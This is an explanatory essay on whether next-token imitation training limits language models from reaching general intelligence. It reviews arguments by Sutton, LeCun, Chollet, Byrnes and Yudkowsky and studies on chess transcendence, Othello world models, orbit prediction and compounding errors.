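# Do machines need to be trained to reason, rather than to imitate, to reach general intelligence?

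## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually a transformer, that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs will lead to it. Sceptics say that a system that learns by copying human writing will get good at sounding like people who reason, but that reasoning itself needs a different kind of training or machine. Defenders point out that developers now also train LLMs on whether their answers are correct and let them work longer on each question.

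A good part of the quarrel comes from the phrase "next-token prediction", which people use for several different things.

### How an LLM learns and answers

Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. In each layer, the network combines the information at each position in the text with information from earlier positions, then transforms the result. After the last layer, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. To write a sentence, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

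The probabilities depend on the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the layers, and training sets those. The training program takes a passage of human text, looks at how much probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, and computes the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the network assigned to token xₜ given all the earlier tokens. A recorded token assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one assigned 0.5 adds 0.69, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L and repeats the process on more text, for trillions of tokens, to produce a base model. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true or on what happened after somebody acted on it. Imitation training is any training that, like this, rewards matching recorded examples regardless of their outcome.

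Developers then train the base model further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so it learns nothing from people's conversations with it.

### One problem, scored twice

Suppose a hundred training documents contain the problem 17 × 6, and each number is a single token. Ninety of the documents continue with the correct answer, 102, and ten continue with 112, the result of a carrying error.

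Imitation training scores a model on the probability it gives to whatever the documents contain. If 90% of the documents contain 102 and 10% contain 112, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.33 per document, when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A model that has learned to multiply and gives 0.999 to 102 and 0.001 to 112 has a higher average loss, about 0.69, even though it is better at multiplication.

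Outcome training is reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own attempts and earns a reward when a check finds the result correct. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches the result or on whether the attempt resembles the documents. A checker gives 1 to every attempt that ends in 102 and 0 to every attempt that ends in 112, so the copying model earns 0.9 on average and the calculating model 0.999. An attempt that writes out 60 + 42 = 102 earns the same 1 as the bare number, even if no document ever set the sum out that way. Such intermediate steps are the model's chain of thought, and an LLM that has learned through outcome training to write them before it answers is a reasoning model.

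The example favours the sceptics. Always choosing the most probable token gives 102 from both models, and a good text predictor can often infer from the rest of the page whether the writer is careful with sums. The two objectives do rank the models differently, but how much that matters in practice is an empirical question.

### Three things that vary separately, and three claims

The objective is what training rewards. The architecture is the structure of the network and the way information flows through it. Test-time computation is the work spent on a question after training, through longer reasoning, repeated attempts or search. A developer can change any of these without changing the others. Outcome training gives a transformer a new objective but keeps its architecture. Researchers used the next-token objective with older architectures before transformers existed. The same trained model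 can answer at once or write ten thousand tokens of reasoning first.

Writers run these together all the time. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, say of models such as GPT-4 that "their underlying architecture remains fundamentally limited by token-level prediction". But token-level prediction is an objective, or else a way of putting out text one token at a time, and a model that has had outcome training still does the latter while nobody scores it any longer on guessing a human's next word. The slip has consequences. Qureshi and colleagues go on to argue that further training cannot close the gap, because it brings behavioural refinements and leaves the architecture as it was. That follows only if the architecture was at fault to begin with. (The further training they discuss there is instruction tuning and training on human feedback, which are also different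 from a check on correctness.)

Kept apart, the sceptical position contains three claims:

- The training claim: predicting human text is the wrong objective for reaching general reasoning.
- The architecture claim: the transformer cannot support general reasoning, whatever its objective.
- The learning claim: general intelligence requires a system whose weights keep changing as it works.

Any of the three claims could be true alone. If a transformer with frozen weights can reach general reasoning through outcome training but never through text prediction, only the training claim is true. If every transformer fails, but a network of another design succeeds through text prediction alone and with its weights frozen afterwards, only the architecture claim is true. If an ordinary transformer trained on ordinary text succeeds, but only when its weights keep updating while it works, only the learning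 claim is true. Test-time computation, which has no claim of its own, comes up mostly as a reply to the architecture claim, since writing out steps lets a model apply the same layers to a problem many more times.

The training claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that text prediction is not enough by itself, which developers who add outcome training have more or less conceded. The strong version is that training should not even start with human text.

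### Who holds what

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds the strong version. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that LLMs learn what a person would say instead of what will happen, and that they have no goal that would make one answer better than another. He wants agents that learn from their own experience all their lives, which commits him to the learning claim too. Patel replies that imitation supplies reasonable first attempts, which training on experience can then improve. Patel also summarizes Sutton's view as a call for a new architecture, though Sutton mostly describes a different source of data and a different goal.

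Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, holds that human-level intelligence needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen in an environment, including after the system's own actions, and that text prediction is a poor way to get one. He would train the world model on video and other sensory data, using a different network architecture, so he combines the training and architecture claims. His opponents hold that predicting text well already forces a network to model what the text is about. They often cite a study in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro reviews this example and several others in *The Mimicry Trap*.

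François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than a large store of skills already learned. Opponents say outcome training and longer test-time computation already let LLMs solve puzzles unlike any they trained on.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for a version of the architecture claim well before LLMs existed. He said that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and need explicit symbolic machinery alongside them. Others reply that networks can learn such machinery unaided. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Gilestro also covers, analysed a transformer that had learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap round, like hours on a clock) and found that it used a small trigonometric algorithm instead of a table of answers.

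Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, defends a form of the learning claim. He holds that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a learning algorithm becomes as its own weights change over millions of steps. He warns readers not to conclude from this that LLMs are dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. Some of his opponents think a model can keep what it learns in its context, the text it has in front of it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), reports that the field largely frames the problem this way. Others expect a solution, including Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who is quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. If that solution updated the weights, it would not refute the learning claim,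 but the claim would no longer be bad news for LLMs.

### What would count as general intelligence

All three claims mention general reasoning or general intelligence, and the verdict on today's models swings with the definition.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Under this definition, a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice the system had. For example, an LLM that has seen a vast number of worked algebra problems shows little intelligence by solving another.

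Four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, reached the opposite conclusion in a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026. They judge general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They use three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. The lowest is adequate conversation, for which they can cite a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say current LLMs meet all but the highest tier, and that nobody denies a person general intelligence for failing to meet it.

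The commentary also rejects Chollet's definition, on the grounds that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi quotes the chess passage in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and objects that a child learns to speak from so little that the child and the LLM must be doing different things. She may be right, but a difference in how two systems learn matters for Chollet's definition and not for the commentary's.

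A third definition asks whether the machine can replace people at work. Patel applied it in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and found the models short of AGI. He rejects the explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology, citing Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy straight away, as a real AGI would. He concludes that the models bring in little value outside coding because they lack the necessary abilities. The *Nature* article treats profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not part of its definition. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that there is a single capacity to measure. It defines general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments, and a system can be superhuman at some of these goals while making errors at others that few people would make.

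If the *Nature* commentary is right, a transformer with frozen weights already has general intelligence, and the architecture and learning claims are both false. The weak training claim is unaffected. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, but the models that won olympiad gold were, so the expert tier is evidence for text prediction plus outcome training, not for text prediction alone.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, Vannacci (2026) objects that the authors treat both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only people are. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. For LLMs, he thinks the known mechanism of statistical optimisation for token prediction is a sufficient explanation. I don't think it is, because it describes how the weights came about but does not explain how the finished network gets from a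 new problem to a correct answer. Vannacci himself grants that the steps are hard to retrace.

### Judging a system by its origin

Gilestro turns this complaint into a general charge against talk of "mere imitation". He argues that critics start out convinced that a certain kind of being lacks some ability, and when it behaves in a way that would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, they relabel the behaviour to keep their conviction. His historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. Printers refused her work in 1772 because they did not believe an African woman had written it. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her and attested that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the error and not the wrongs. He argues that what an LLM's training rewarded is a separate matter from what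 the trained system does, since neurons only pass signals along and nobody infers from this that brains cannot reason.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, writing in the Daily Nous discussion, thinks origin is good evidence when judging intelligence. A big enough look-up table could give every right answer with no intelligence at all, so output alone cannot show that a system is intelligent. Likewise, a shopper who knows that convincing fake fruit is around should stop trusting a quick glance. Maudlin is right about output alone, but his argument counts against LLMs only if they resemble the table in some way that matters, and they are far too small to be such a table. Gilestro calculates that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, takes up about 140 gigabytes, 30 to 100 times less than its training text. It can memorise particular passages, but not all of the text.

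Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then judge it by those tests. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, because imitation training directly pushes a model towards passing for human. It is much weaker for tests whose results don't depend on human impressions. Salvaggio concedes this for programming, since code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

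Gilestro asks sceptics for a test that somebody could run, that would count equally for a human, and that they set before the results come in. The claim that "whatever an LLM does is imitation, because it learned by predicting text" offers no such test. The training claim can provide one if its supporters name a class of problems that a network trained only on text will fail, whatever its size, and that the same network will solve after outcome training. Byrnes proposes a test for the learning claim, in which an LLM is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, given the textbooks as context, and asked questions that go beyond them. He strongly predicts that the LLM could not answer them, though a person could after some weeks or months of study. He says nobody has done the experiment.

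## Whether learning from human text limits a model to human ability

The obvious worry about imitation training is that if people wrote every example, even a perfect imitator would write no better than they do. Sutton goes further and doubts that imitation gives a system any knowledge, even at a human level.

### Sutton's argument from goals

Sutton argued to Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen. Each training example pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and Sutton thinks a model does not gain a world model by mimicking people who have one.

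Sutton adds that intelligence needs a goal, following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because the model's predictions don't change the tokens it receives. Without a goal, he argues, no answer is right or wrong. He considers prior knowledge an initial guess about the truth, so if there is no truth about what to say, imitation can't supply prior knowledge either. He therefore rejects the usual plan of training on text first and on rewards afterwards.

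Patel disputes nearly all of this. He thinks a network has to build a world model to predict trillions of tokens of internet text. He also says that next-token prediction already consists of a prediction and an update on the surprise. Sutton answers that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. Patel also cites the LLM that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seems to have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton mostly accepts this example. He says a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but it has to learn from experience what its actions do in the physical world.

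Sutton and Patel also disagree about how children learn. Sutton says infants wave their hands and try out sounds without an example of which action to take, and that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which takes too many steps for anyone to reason out alone. Each generation instead copies its elders and makes small adjustments. Sutton accepts Henrich's account but calls it a small thing on top of trial and error. In this case, though, imitation with small adjustments still gave people methods that none of them could have invented.

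The step about goals in Sutton's argument holds for a base model, before any outcome training. The loss favors 102 over 112 as an answer to 17 × 6 only through how often each appears in the documents. But the claim that there is no ground truth is too strong, because each document has a definite next token and training corrects the model against it. A base model lacks any check on whether an answer is correct, and any experience of what its own actions lead to. Sutton is also right that an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change the weights once they are frozen, though that bears on the learning claim.

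The argument that imitation cannot supply prior knowledge fails, because imitation gave the model a very useful initial guess about the right answer before anybody had defined "right". Once somebody adds a checker, the model that copied the documents earns a reward on nine attempts in ten. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would earn one about once in 100,000 attempts. In Sutton's own agent design, the part that predicts the consequences of actions similarly learns from what happened, not mainly from reward.

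When Patel presses him on why LLMs are the wrong starting point, Sutton appeals to history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computation overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. He tells Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been. He suggests that this is because researchers get locked into it, though he admits that he is speculating about the cause. This may turn out to be a good forecast, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that imitation cannot supply prior knowledge.

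### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning from human text need not limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote it, because predicting a piece of text can demand more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Somebody who writes "8633, 89, 97" only has to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factorise it to predict the rest. Factorising is easy when the primes are small, but nobody has a practical method for it when they are very large.

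Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and write down what they saw, whereas the model has to predict the results before it reads them. News stories record events that perhaps no human could have predicted. People also spend hours or days revising text that the model must predict with one forward pass per token. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. To predict a pupil's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, it helps to know both the correct answer and the kind of carrying error that pupil makes.

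The argument also weakens Sutton's first step. Human text contains a lot about what happened, and to predict a table of results well, a model must predict, to some extent, how the experiment came out. But other people took the actions that led to those results, so Sutton can still say that the model never sees the results of its own actions.

Yudkowsky overreached when he called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter objects that brains also make predictions, and that perfectly predicting the signals in a human retina would be as hard as perfectly predicting the internet. Yudkowsky agrees that a general comparison of the two tasks would be false, and says he only meant to rebut the idea that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text.

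Another commenter grants that a perfect predictor would have to be very smart but sees no reason why a real network, with limited size and data, should come close to perfect. Some web pages probably print an encryption key together with its prime factors, so a perfect predictor would have to break encryption. No one expects an LLM to do that just because it would lower the loss. This objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main point. The loss keeps falling as predictions improve beyond what a person could manage, so the objective doesn't limit a model to human ability. But we can't learn from the objective alone how far a particular network will get.

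A model can also have an ability without showing it. Even if a base model can do better than the people who wrote its training text, sampling from it will still produce text like theirs, because a better answer counts as a prediction error. This is why the model that had learned to multiply had a higher loss than the one that copied the documents.

### How an imitator can beat its examples

Programs that sample from a model have a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability that the model gives it. Lower temperatures shift the odds towards the most likely option, and near 0 the program picks it almost every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that lowering the temperature can make a model trained to imitate better than everyone it learned from.

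They first prove that an imitator can't do this at a temperature of 1. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data and all face the same positions. A perfect imitator gives each move the average of the probabilities that the players give it, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so at least one player does as well as the model. At a low temperature, however, the model plays the most popular move, which works like a vote.

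Suppose that in every position 40% of players choose the best move, while six worse moves get 10% each. A model trained only on these players' games and sampled at a temperature of 1 would choose the best move 40% of the time, like a typical player. If it always chose the most likely move instead, it would play perfectly, even though the players it learned from are usually wrong, because no single error is as common as the best move.

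If instead 60% of players grab a pawn that the opponent has left as bait and 40% find the best move, sampling is still right 40% of the time, but choosing the most likely move is always wrong. This can happen even if most players avoid the bait. If 45% take it, 40% find the best move and 15% do something else, the model still takes the bait. Choosing the most likely move therefore removes errors that differ from person to person but reinforces errors that many people share. In text, the same method would reduce slips in arithmetic but do harm wherever a misconception is more common than the truth.

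Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training transformers with 50 million weights to predict the next character in records of real games from the website Lichess. They gave the networks neither the rules nor a view of the board, and trained each one only on games by players rated below a certain cap. They then estimated each network's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels.

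| Highest player rating in the training games | Network's rating near temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its training players |

The first network ended up rated roughly 500 points above the best players it had seen, which is a large gap in chess. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the team attributes to a lack of diversity in the data. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold for players rated 1500 and 2000, presumably because stronger players miss the same things.

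The real networks also fell far short of the perfect play in the worked example. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised how often the network with the 1000 cap chose Stockfish's preferred move from 23% to about 30%, and raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average. The gain was much larger in a few positions, which makes sense if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders.

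Their theory also covers a second case, which probably matters more for LLMs. Suppose one player is excellent in openings but guesses in endgames, and another has the opposite strengths. If their guesses are spread over many moves, the most popular move is the right one in both phases, and a model that imitates both players beats either of them. An LLM trained on the writing of doctors, lawyers and engineers might likewise know more than any of them. But in every such case, somebody in the data already had the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say they have evidence only that models can remove errors, not that they can find solutions no human expert could devise.

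### Whether prediction produces a world model

To outperform all the people whose text it learns from, a model would need to learn something the examples do not directly contain, such as the rules that generated them. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. They never showed it a board or told it which squares are neighbours. Its top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

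Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%. They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the main network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong on about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

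A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then let the computation continue. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network had a representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

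This contradicts Sutton if he means that sequence prediction can never produce a model of whatever underlies the sequence. It does not show that prediction produces a complete or reliable model.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four where players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board. A better test is whether the model treats two different histories as equivalent when they lead to the same situation.

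They applied this test to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, for journeys taken from taxi records. The network trained on shortest routes made nearly all legal turns, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the network often allowed different continuations, and it scored 0.10 out of 1 on this measure. The team also drew the street map implied by the routes of a network trained on random walks through the city. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

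The flaws mattered when the network had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced.

The Othello networks showed the same pattern. The one trained on random games passed the new tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them. There were far more random games, so quantity might explain the difference. In the taxi experiment, though, a third network trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network, all still roughly shortest paths, handled detours no better. Variety seems to matter more than volume. This is a problem for LLMs because people write with a purpose, as champions play and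 taxi drivers drive, and leave out most of the strange situations that would reveal errors in a model's internal map.

### Planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the physics behind them. The idea for the test came from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would go because he had found that orbits are ellipses, but his laws did not describe forces. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and many other phenomena.

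The team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

If the network already worked with something like Newton's laws, it should have learned to predict forces easily, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law from the same amount of data, so the task was feasible.

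Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole Othello board. When the board was wrong, the set of legal moves it implied was often right. The networks tended to merge different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is to be expected, because the loss directly rewards only the distinctions that help with prediction. Still, the networks learned a lot from predicting moves. A transformer trained to say which colour had more discs reached 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it had not.

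The researchers tried a small version of the force experiment on three commercial reasoning models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about even those three models, let alone current ones. The prompt gave ten force values for each solar system without labelling them as forces, so a model could have known Newton's law and not realised that it applied.

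*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) revisits the orbit experiment and traces part of the trouble to splitting positions into thousands of separate tokens. When the researchers used fewer tokens, or had the network output positions as ordinary numbers, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. It learned a Newtonian model only when they also cut the context to the last two positions. Two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, the kind of information Newton's laws use, but are too few to fit an ellipse. The setting was simpler than the original, with one time interval between observations instead of two.

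So a transformer trained to predict the next position can learn Kepler's model or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it sees. The failure in 2025 didn't prove that prediction can't lead to a physical law. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a context of two positions is a natural choice only for someone who already knows the physics.

This fits a complaint Sutton makes later in his interview with Patel. He says that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, finds a solution to the training problems. If several solutions exist, nothing in the method favours the one that carries over to new problems, so people adjust the system until it finds that one. An ellipse and a force law both predict the next position, and people had to steer the network to the force law. Outcome training also uses gradient descent, so if Sutton is right,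 replacing human text with rewards would not solve the problem by itself.

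## Whether errors build up over long chains of steps

The network trained on Manhattan taxi routes gave good directions until researchers forced it to make a few wrong turns. An LLM's own mistakes can have the same effect, because it reads its earlier tokens as it writes. Researchers call such models autoregressive, and LeCun thinks this design dooms LLMs on long answers.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun made the argument in a series of posts, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. Picture all the correct answers to a question as a tree that branches at each token, and let e be the probability that any given token leaves the tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

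P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun grants that training can make e smaller but says it can't remove the problem, and that fixing it requires a model that isn't autoregressive. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still saying "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at New York University in September 2025.

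Even if the formula is right, it doesn't show that LLMs are doomed. The length at which half of all answers are correct is about 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step, so halving e doubles that length. The length would stop growing only if e stopped falling.

Accuracy also improves a lot if the model can correct its mistakes. If it corrects 99% of them, the rate of remaining errors drops to 0.00001 per token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 99% of the time. But errors still build up in longer answers, and at 100,000 tokens the figure is back to 37%.

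Checking the work in parts does better. Suppose we split the 100,000 tokens into 100 parts of 1,000, a perfect checker examines each part, and the model redoes any part that fails. Even with no other repairs, each attempt at a part succeeds 37% of the time, so a part takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole job takes about 272,000 tokens. The number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the length of the job, and the chance of success doesn't shrink. A perfect checker is hard to get. A good set of tests for a computer program comes close, but nothing comparable exists for an essay.

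So the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether trained systems with a checker really make independent, unrecoverable errors. LeCun himself told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

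Suppose 1,000-token answers contain one error on average. If errors occur independently, 37% of answers contain none. If they come in bunches of ten, about 90% contain none, because the same number of errors falls on fewer answers. Dependence can also increase the total number of errors if one mistake leads the model to make more.

The assumption of a constant e is subtler. Differences in risk between tokens hardly matter, because the result depends on the average. But that average often shouldn't stay the same as answers get longer. For example, a model that writes out 60 + 42 before answering 17 × 6 uses more tokens, but each one is easier to get right.

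LeCun's third assumption, that an answer never returns to the tree of correct answers once it has left, is the least plausible. A wrong line in a proof does no lasting harm if the model later identifies the error and says so, and outcome training can reward models for doing this. Most questions also have many acceptable answers, while the assumption would be reasonable if only one exact sequence of tokens counted as correct.

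### An older result about copying an expert

Robotics researchers worried about compounding errors long before LLMs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied a learner that copies an expert's actions, such as a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show how to steer in the middle of the lane. Once the program drifts towards the kerb, it has no example to follow, because the driver never got into that situation.

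Let ε be the chance of a mistake per step while the learner is still on the expert's path, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the learner lost for the rest of the task, so a mistake at the first step costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on:

expected bad steps ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

With ε at 0.001, a task of 100 steps can contain about 5 bad steps, and a task of 200 steps about 20. If the learner recovered from every mistake immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. An LLM trained by imitation is in the same position as the steering program, because it practises continuing text that people wrote and then has to continue its own.

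Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the learner's shortfall need not grow with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead fixed the number of demonstrations and asked how well a learner does if it trains with the same kind of loss as an LLM. They found that the guarantee on its performance need not get worse as tasks get longer, under three conditions. The total reward for the task must have a fixed limit (say, 1 for success and 0 for failure), the learner must apply one shared rule at every step, and that rule must be able to represent what the expert does. Although the learner can make more mistakes in a longer task, each demonstration also contains more steps, which makes a faulty rule easier to detect during training.

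Human text is messier than examples from a single consistent expert, so we can't use the theorem to predict how an LLM will behave. But the theorem does rule out a purely mathematical argument that training by imitation must make errors compound.

### A failure that starts in training

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) think LeCun's argument misses the deeper problem, which is that training on correct text doesn't always produce good predictions in the first place. If a model's individual predictions are good and errors merely build up, a program that checks and backtracks could still get a good plan out of it. But they built a very simple task where the training doesn't produce good predictions.

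The model sees a list of connections between numbered points, in random order. The connections form several separate paths that all lead away from one starting point. The model also sees the start and a goal, which lies at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. For example, suppose the paths from 7 are:

- 7 → 3 → 12 → 40
- 7 → 25 → 8 → 61

If the goal is 61, the answer is 7, 25, 8, 61. The easy method is to work backwards. Only 8 leads to 61 and only 25 leads to 8, so the first move must be to 25.

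Imitation training undermines this because the model's input always includes the correct answer so far when it predicts the next token. The model can predict 8 by looking up which point follows 25 in the list, and 61 by looking up which point follows 8, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

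The shortcut fails only at the first move, where 7 leads to both 3 and 25. In principle the model could still learn to look ahead from that one token. But it already predicts the later tokens perfectly, so it no longer learns anything from them. Without the shortcut, it might have learned from them to trace the path backwards one step at a time. Now it would have to discover the whole backward procedure at once, with no credit for getting part of it right. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to search 100,000 combinations. More examples don't help, because the shortcut works on those too.

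The results matched the researchers' predictions. They trained a pretrained GPT-2, a small transformer from scratch, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which is right half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first move, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

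They tried two remedies. The first hid the earlier part of the answer behind dummy tokens during training, so that the model had to produce the whole route from the list and the goal. On most graphs the models couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier ones they learned the task and solved new graphs. The second remedy, writing the route backwards from goal to start, worked much better, even for models trained from scratch.

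The second remedy still uses next-token prediction, so the objective alone doesn't cause the failure. It fails here when the text puts the hardest decision first and leaves out the reasoning behind it. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge earlier theoretical work showing that such tasks become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps before the answer. They also suspect that the same flaw makes LLMs write stories with contrived endings, but they haven't tested this.

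They slightly overstate the problem when they say that no checking program could rescue a model that fails in this way. When this task has five paths, a program that rejects any route ending at the wrong point would need only five attempts on average to find the right one. But if a task had ten such forks in a row and errors could not be detected until the end, guessing would succeed about once in ten million attempts.

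This is good evidence for the weak training claim but not for the architecture claim, because Mamba failed along with the transformers, and the same transformers succeeded once the order changed.

### Whether long tasks fail at a constant rate

To remove planning from the problem, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to carry out a long series of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the series went on, so e rose rather than staying constant, which favours LeCun. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but reasoning models largely didn't, which suggests that it comes from the way models continue text by default and that further training can remove it.

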